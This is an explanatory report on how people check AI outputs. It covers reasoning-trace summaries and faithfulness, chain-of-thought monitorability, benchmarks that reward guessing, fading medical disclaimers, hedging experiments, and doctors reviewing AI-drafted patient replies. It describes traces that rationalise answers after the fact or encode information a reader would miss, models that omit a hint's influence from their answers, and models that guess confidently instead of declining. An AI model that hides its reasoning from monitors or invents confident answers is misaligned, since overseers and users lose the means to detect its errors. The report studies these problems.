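A summary is easier to read than a trace, which can be very long, so it can also make checking easier. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem, and that most users could not understand such text. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that put plain-language versions beside extracts from the traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

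A summary of a model's reasoning trace can remove the parts that a checker needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may drop hedges, corrections and abandoned attempts, which help a reader judge how confident to be. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was or add claims that the trace doesn't support.

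Panfilov and colleagues found that full traces were more detailed than the summaries the companies provide. A summary may leave out, for example, whether the model stated its answer before or after working through the steps.

If a model reaches an answer before writing the steps that lead to it, those steps should reassure a reader less, because they may justify the answer without independently confirming it. The answer may still be right, since people often guess a solution and then check it, and a model may recall a result before working through it. Someone who reads only a tidy summary may be unable to tell whether the steps produced the answer or were written to justify it.

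### What a full trace can misreport

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it can fail:

- The model reaches an answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- Writing the trace helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation.
- The model encodes information in its choice or order of words, which a normal reader would not notice.

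Researchers can test for the first problem by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it when the hint changes the answer. In older Anthropic research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on newer open-weight models and also compared their traces with their final answers.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in the trace | Mentioned the hint in the answer |
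|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

A user who saw only the answers would almost never have learned about the hint. These figures come from a keyword search, which can count a passing mention of the hint as an admission that it mattered. When another AI model judged the traces, it rated 84.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's as faithful and 56.9% of those from a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The smaller model's traces were about four times as long, so a longer trace is not necessarily more faithful. Traces can reveal much that answers leave out, but how much depends on the model, and users can't easily tell whether the trace they are reading is faithful.

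Access to a trace isn't enough for a reliable check, because even a reader with all the relevant information may miss an error. Li and colleagues had a jury of three AI models judge analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, it chose the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, it caught only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. All three jurors accepted one mistaken account of how a program could overflow its memory, though two human experts rejected it. Because the jurors were AI models, the result doesn't measure how well people read traces.

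Every word a model writes while reasoning takes time and computing power, so developers under pressure to cut costs have reason to train models to write shorter traces. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models this way and measured how much reading a trace helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions.

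In 11 of 15 settings, the traces became less helpful after the training. In one, they became about 70% shorter and roughly half as helpful, but in another they became 65% shorter and slightly more helpful. Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, which no explanation could have fixed. Except under very heavy compression, the shorter traces usually still revealed when a user's opinion or a misleading medical hint had swayed the answer. A company can therefore save money on reasoning without making the trace less useful, but it has to choose the training method carefully and test the result.

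Traces from the most advanced models may be becoming less informative for other reasons. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour from what it writes. The model could also do far more without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remained legible. If this continues, users would have less to check even if a company published every trace.

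### Better design or less checking?

These changes fit the prediction that companies under pressure cut what reviewers need, and also the simpler explanation that most users are better served by less detail. Both can be partly right, since a shorter display may help the majority while leaving a minority unable to check the work.

Users got back more of the information that companies could provide with little burden or risk. File names are easy to display, and Anthropic restored them in Claude Code's verbose mode during the same round of complaints. Thinking summaries take computing power and cause delay, and they remain available only through a setting that users must find. Full traces could help competitors, and users of the big closed models don't get them. The incentive argument predicts this pattern. But full traces are also the hardest of the three to read, so a designer who cared only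 about the average user might have made the same choices.

Cherny's statement that most users preferred the shorter display supports the design explanation, but it doesn't show that people catch as many mistakes with it, since they can like a display that hides problems. The business users SAP surveyed preferred screens with more information, though only in mock-ups. A product manager in the February discussion observed that hiding information can easily look like an improvement to someone who doesn't understand why users value it.

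An experiment could do much to decide between the explanations. Anthropic could randomly show some users file names and others counts, then compare how soon they interrupted the agent after it went wrong, how much work they threw away and how many mistakes remained at the end. It would need to analyse the sessions that went wrong separately, because in the others there is little for users to catch with the extra detail. A second experiment could test thinking summaries the same way and also measure the time that everyone spends waiting for them.

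If users with the shorter display caught as many mistakes and finished sooner, the change would be good design. If they caught fewer, and Anthropic kept it anyway to save computing power or reduce delay, the crowding-out explanation would be stronger. The effect might also be small for people who build small websites and large for those who work in a big, unfamiliar codebase.

Anthropic may already collect some relevant data. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that code leaked in March 2026 appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. Anthropic could compare how often users become frustrated with and without the extra detail, though this would miss mistakes that users never notice.

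Cherny and Kilpatrick both argued from low reading rates, which are weaker evidence than they seem because how many people read something depends on how the tool presents it. When Cherny said that most people didn't look at Claude Code's thinking, the tool already hid it behind a keyboard shortcut, which may partly explain the low rate.

Users also keep poor defaults. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users kept the new setting even after the company added notices about how to change it. Anthropic reversed the change in April after complaints, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The number of people who kept the setting was a poor measure of whether users were satisfied with it.

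A display can also be worth having even if people rarely use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users read the thinking summary in only 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and that in five of those they stop a mistake that would have wasted an hour. The summaries save 300 minutes. If they delay every session by 10 seconds, the delays add up to about 167 minutes and the summaries are worthwhile, but at 30 seconds per session the delays add up to 500 minutes, more than the summaries save. The reading rate is 2% in both cases, so the company can't use it to determine whether the summaries are worthwhile.

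Making the summaries optional avoids most of this delay, since only the people who want them have to wait. This works well for users who know they need the information, but less well for those who would have noticed a problem by chance, because they have to suspect something is wrong before turning the summaries on.

The few people who do read the details can also help everyone else. Anthropic's staff and tests did not at first reproduce the faults behind the complaints about Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026. The company said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults. One user had posted a detailed analysis that drew partly on Claude's stored thinking. Cherny disputed some of its conclusions and said the data was flawed because, once Claude Code hid the thinking, it no longer appeared in the transcripts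 that users could analyse.

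## Uncertainty signals and warnings in chatbots and search

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually sees the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning behind it. No one else reviews the answer before they act on it, so they have to decide whether to check it. An uncertainty signal can help them decide, but many answers carry none. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots often sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong, which can lead users to assume the answers are reliable.

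### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Of every 100 answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90 are right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident.

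A chatbot can be well calibrated without helping readers decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it labels every answer 60% certain, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reader with time to check 50 answers has to pick them at random and will find about 20 of the 40 errors. Another chatbot also gets 60 right, but it labels half of its answers 90% certain (45 are right) and the other half 30% certain (15 are right). It is also perfectly calibrated, and a reader who checks the less certain half will find 35 errors.

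Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A model can avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", but many guess instead. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

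### How tests reward guessing

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented fact. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing can still score higher by guessing.

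Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2.

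OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined only 1%. The table shows these results rescored under the proposed rule.

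| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. The order reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. The newer model could also have won on accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined, since three correct guesses in 52 would have been enough. Both models score below zero at a threshold of 0.5, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. They might have done better if the test had announced the penalty, because they could then have declined more often.

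A single threshold can't suit every use, because a wrong dose can kill someone while a wrong film recommendation does little harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm would be impractical, since harm depends on the application and the user. They argue that stating the threshold matters more than choosing the perfect one, because a model can then adjust its answers to it. The rule also ignores hedged answers and treats a small error the same as a dangerous one.

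### Which tests have changed

The paper proposed changing the field's main benchmarks, because a few separate tests for invented answers would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. The clearest adoption of the proposal since then is still a separate test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, which gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. This is the paper's proposed rule with a threshold of 0.5. The company also runs a legal benchmark that now gives no credit to work containing a significant fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement.

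In its post, OpenAI called for changes to the main scoreboards but announced none to its own tests. Its newer model already declined to answer far more often than o4-mini, so developers can change a model's behaviour without waiting for benchmarks to change. The scores don't show whether OpenAI did this by penalising wrong answers in training.

AA-Omniscience has shown the same pattern as OpenAI's example. In an earlier 2026 version of the ranking, GPT-5.5 came first for accuracy but third on the net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so comparing it with accuracy gives a rough measure of how often a model answered wrongly when it could have declined. The table includes Artificial Analysis's later result for Claude Fable 5.1 and the current leader from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

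| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong (by subtraction) | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Claude Fable 5.2 leads mostly because it answers more questions correctly. On the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did so only 4% of the time, but their net scores were lower because they got fewer questions right.

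This ranking also depends on the threshold. At 0.9, where each wrong answer loses nine points, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29 per 100 questions. The two Gemini models would beat that if they got just 15% of the questions right. A hospital and a trivia app developer could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results, though Claude Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told the penalty.

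The rate at which a model gives wrong answers to questions it doesn't know can mislead buyers who look at nothing else. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the earlier ranking, at 1%. A model can achieve a rate this low by declining to answer almost every question, which makes it safe but not very useful.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have become less likely to say that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured this change in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* by testing models released between 2022 and 2025. They wrote 500 questions based on what patients commonly search for online, and collected 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question and image three times to every suitable model.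 They searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

For the written questions, the share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average for 2024 also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Among OpenAI's models alone, the share still fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

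The decline for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 to 1.05% for 2025. But in their results for individual models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

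The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't tell the user that the model has limits. Someone who follows that advice still gets much of the protection a disclaimer should provide, so the figures probably overstate how much caution the answers lost. The researchers also queried the models through their programming interfaces, which leave out any notice that a company's app shows around the conversation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes notices that the AI can make mistakes as ubiquitous on the major platforms. People using the apps may therefore have still seen a general warning on the screen when the answer no longer included one.

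Even when disclaimers were common, their frequency did not closely match the level of danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can poison someone. Models warned more often when an image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 52% of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall.

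Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Developers may have removed warnings as their models improved. It could also be a coincidence of timing, since newer models are both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, possibly for unrelated reasons.

### Google's health warnings

Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, published in the Guardian in February 2026, reported that people who searched for medical advice saw no disclaimer at first. According to the full article, republished in the Irish Examiner, they had to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer answer to find one. There, in smaller, lighter type, Google told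 them to consult a professional and added that "AI responses may include mistakes."

Google did not deny that the disclaimer appeared only there. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice, and said the summaries often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". Google has since removed AI Overviews for some medical searches.

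Google's reply answers part of the criticism, since telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is more useful than showing them a disclaimer. But advice to see a doctor doesn't warn readers that the summary may be wrong. Someone could read a mistaken statement about their test results, conclude that they were healthy and see no reason to follow the advice. Sonali Sharma, who led the study of disclaimers, told the Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people, which discourages them from searching further. Readers who are reassured are also less likely to click "Show more".

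As with Claude Code's thinking summaries, users find the warning only if they already suspect they need it. The Guardian's report doesn't include data on how many people clicked or whether those who saw the warning acted differently.

### Is a standing disclaimer worth keeping?

A standing disclaimer uses the same words whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can make readers more cautious in general but can't help them choose which answers to check. In the example of the 100 answers, a reader with time for 50 checks would still find about 20 of the 40 errors with a standing disclaimer, but could find 35 with a signal that varies with the risk of error.

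Removing standing disclaimers would therefore make little difference to people who already know that chatbots make mistakes and who check important answers. Many participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues fitted this description, including those who saw no uncertainty signal. But they had degrees and experience with chatbots, so they can't represent everyone who searches for a symptom. For people who would otherwise check nothing, a general warning may be better than none. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust.

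The loss of the disclaimers would be easier to accept if something better had replaced them. Sharma and colleagues want warnings that adapt to the seriousness of the question. That would improve on a fixed sentence, but a more serious question isn't necessarily one the model is more likely to get wrong. A model may answer a grave question about a common drug correctly almost every time, and get a trivial question about a rare one wrong. A good warning would account for both seriousness and risk of error, which requires a usable estimate of the model's uncertainty.

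### What hedges do to users

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges make people more careful. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, four right and four wrong, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). All participants could also use any other source.

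| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, general hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

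First-person hedges improved accuracy by almost nine percentage points, a statistically significant gain. General hedges produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) write in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that the hedges in this experiment did not improve accuracy, but the published results contradict this. They may have been thinking of a narrower comparison within the group that saw first-person hedges, where people were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%).

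The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw hedges on some answers were right 52.0% of the time if the answer carried a hedge and 43.6% if it didn't. People who never saw hedges were right 33.0% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that seeing some hedges made people more careful with every answer. People also reported searching the internet themselves more often for answers with a hedge (34.1%) than for those without (23.0%).

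This gives some support to standing disclaimers, since a warning that carries no information can still prompt people to check. But participants saw only eight answers, and people who read the same warning every day may stop noticing it, as users of permission prompts did.

The group without AI did best largely because the AI was wrong half of the time, far more often than most products. As a rough estimate, if people remained as accurate as they were in the study on questions the AI got right, and likewise on those it got wrong, an AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it. With first-person hedges, 58% would be enough. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would get about 83% correct without hedges and 86% with them. The benefit of hedging would shrink to three points, while half of the AI's answers would still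 contain hedges.

More detailed signals have not worked better. Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave them similar medical questions. One group saw no uncertainty signal, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw individual words shaded in red according to the model's uncertainty when generating them. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

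Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose somewhat both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading did not help people tell the difference. One reason may be that the model's probability for a word does not measure truth. A model can split its probability between two words that mean the same thing, or assign high probability to every word of a false statement. Readers may then take the absence of shading as a sign that the text is correct.

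The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened the linked sources for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without signals, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Skipping those searches would have saved time at little risk if the scores had been reliable, but the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current methods often produce. None of the signals improved accuracy. It was lowest with the single score, at 61.7%, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The formats also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

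Poelitz and colleagues tested how much it matters where an AI hedges. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one from a set of similar pieces that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen correctly. With the AI's usual short messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge if the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

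The researchers added the hedges themselves and knew which choices were wrong, which no product can know. Even with these hedges, people accepted more than a third of the errors. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people followed the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The models also seldom signaled uncertainty unprompted, asking for clarification in 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model.

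Random hedges helped in the medical experiment, but poorly placed ones did not help in the puzzle, and the opportunity to check may explain the difference. Someone who doubts a medical answer can open another website, so even an uninformative hedge can lead them to the right answer. Someone who can't see the puzzle pieces can only accept or reject the choice, so a misplaced hedge pushes them towards the wrong decision. If this is right, a reviewer with 40 cases an hour is in a position closer to that of the person with the puzzle, because they have no time to look anything up and depend on the signal being accurate.

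None of these experiments put participants under the pressure of a real job. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount however long they took, which gave participants a mild reason to hurry, but nobody had a queue of work or a manager. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives first-person hedges as an example of how to discourage overreliance, and warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

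### Do users prefer confident answers?

Critics of AI companies often assume that confident answers sell better, and a common training method gives one reason to believe this. After the first stage of a chatbot's training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the more confident answer, the chatbot will learn to sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that this kind of training penalises expressions of uncertainty, according to the summary by Poelitz and colleagues.

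Kalai and colleagues add that models are often well calibrated after their first stage of training and may become less so afterwards. Their example is GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the type of training that uses such rewards. But a model that stops expressing doubt can still have information about how likely it is to be right. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human preferences gave fairly well-calibrated estimates when asked how confident they were. A company could therefore show more of a model's uncertainty than its ordinary answers do.

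Preference ratings are a poor guide to what users would want if they knew which answers were wrong. A rater who compares two answers for a minute sees a hedge immediately but may never discover an error. Customers likewise notice every "I don't know" but only some of the mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers, that could be partly because the faults in those answers are harder to see.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that hedging could drive customers away. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant "didn't feel I could trust it" because the answers were so non-committal. General hedges did not reduce willingness but did less to improve accuracy, so a company that tested both and kept the one users liked would have chosen the less protective one.

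Other evidence suggests that people don't always prefer a system that sounds confident. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people rated the AI system about the same with and without uncertainty signals, and their comments on the single score and the diagram were largely positive. In an SAP survey, business users were more likely to choose a screen with warnings about low-confidence recommendations. OpenAI also released a model that declined to answer more than half of the questions on SimpleQA, and it promotes its models' lower rates of invented answers. Buyers who have to pay for mistakes may well prefer a system that signals uncertainty. The preference for confidence therefore probably depends on the wording, the user and who bears the consequences of an error.

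The idea that companies removed warnings to please users is still conjecture. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may put fluent conversation and engagement ahead of disclaimers, but acknowledge that they could not trace the decline to any particular design decision. Gina Neff, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the Guardian that Google designed AI Overviews "for speed, not accuracy", but this is an outside expert's judgement. Benchmarks that reward guessing could produce overconfident models even if no one at the company wanted to flatter users. Developers may also have decided that a warning repeated in every medical answer no longer helped.

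Companies could answer part of the question by randomly assigning users to different versions, as Anthropic could with Claude Code's display. They could record how often people return, open a source, or act on a wrong answer. If hedges prevented errors but also drove people away, a company would have to decide how many users it was willing to lose.

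## Doctors checking AI: patient messages and breast cancer screening

Chatbot users have to judge medical answers alone, but many hospitals now have a doctor correct an AI-drafted reply before it goes to the patient. This puts a human in the loop, but the doctor usually has a full inbox. Breast cancer screening in Sweden also had more work than its specialists had time for. A trial there tested a different approach, in which software sorted the images by risk and the riskiest tenth got a second reader.

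### How a draft reaches the doctor

Patients write to their doctors through portals connected to the hospital's electronic health records. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, and that patient messages rose 157% during the pandemic. KevinMD's *Can generative artificial intelligence help clinicians better manage patient messages?* puts the increase at 57%. The larger figure may come from misreading "157% of the earlier level" as a rise of 157%.

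Epic Systems, which makes health record software, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies to patient messages in April 2023, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems have since used generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how Epic's tool worked at a Dutch university hospital. One model sorted each incoming message into general questions, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using the message, instructions for that category, and selected facts from the patient's record, such as allergies and current medicines. The doctor saw the draft with the message and could start from it or from a blank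 reply. The hospital required doctors to review each draft, so the software did not let them send one straight to the patient.

At UC San Diego Health, the software also added a line telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example in which this line already appears at the end of the AI's draft. Unless the doctor deletes it, the patient will read that the doctor reviewed the message, whether or not the doctor did so carefully.

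### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a serious fault. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

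At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each fault, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the fault in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

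The two most dangerous drafts were faulty mainly because of what they left out. A doctor who checked the ketoacidosis draft sentence by sentence could have found sensible advice about stomach viruses and nothing to correct. To notice the problem, the doctor had to consider the child's symptoms as if there were no draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

The study was small and used fictional patients. Every physician saw drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but doctors might then check the drafts less closely.

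### Editing and time in real clinics

In 2023, 52 physicians at UC San Diego Health volunteered to try the AI drafts. The hospital randomly chose about half of them to start three weeks before the others, and 70 colleagues without drafts were a second comparison group. Tai-Seale and colleagues designed the study to detect a 20% cut in time spent answering messages. Instead, reading time rose by 21.8%, time spent writing replies did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer.

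The median reading time rose by only about five seconds, to around 31 seconds. At four words a second, a hundred-word draft takes 25 seconds to read, so many doctors probably hadn't read the whole draft when they chose how to reply. They could still read the rest afterwards.

At the Dutch hospital, 100 physicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of it. The draft contributed substantially to only about a quarter of all replies. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies that began blank. When doctors started from a draft and then discarded most of it, they took 171 seconds. A poor draft seems to waste more time than a good one saves, although doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages may have differed in difficulty.

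*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look through. The time to answer a message still fell by 6.76%.

The broader evidence is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from 2026, found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts, edited almost all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. Many still felt less burdened. That benefits exhausted staff, but the consequences for patients depend on whether the drafts spared doctors typing or thinking about the case.

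Low use could also mean that doctors are reviewing the drafts and rejecting the bad ones. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics, of which clinicians had used only 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians did seem to reject the worse drafts.

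Clinicians were better at avoiding drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or data. Drafts that failed to send the patient for urgent care, or left out what to do if symptoms worsened, were relatively more common among those the clinicians used. This agrees with the simulation, but the evidence is weak because the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a difference of about one percentage point may reflect only one or two messages. Clinicians may also have corrected some errors before sending, because the checker examined the drafts and not the final replies.

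Clinicians elsewhere also say they don't check everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey about AI-drafted clinical documents (mostly discharge summaries and referral letters), professionals said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Yet 64% of respondents had encountered a clinically relevant error.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth tried to estimate how much editing a draft needs by comparing models' drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. In one set of 300 messages, drafts from small models without special training covered about 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Clinicians answer differently from one another, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. The researchers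 did not time any editing.

The models were particularly poor at asking patients questions. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested the medicine might require her to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

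Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that a draft would help doctors substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. Adapting the models to how clinicians write reduced the estimated editing by 26%. But doctors may find it harder to doubt a draft that sounds more like them. Clinicians were still responsible for reviewing and editing Epic's drafts as of October 2026, according to *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (2026).

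### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

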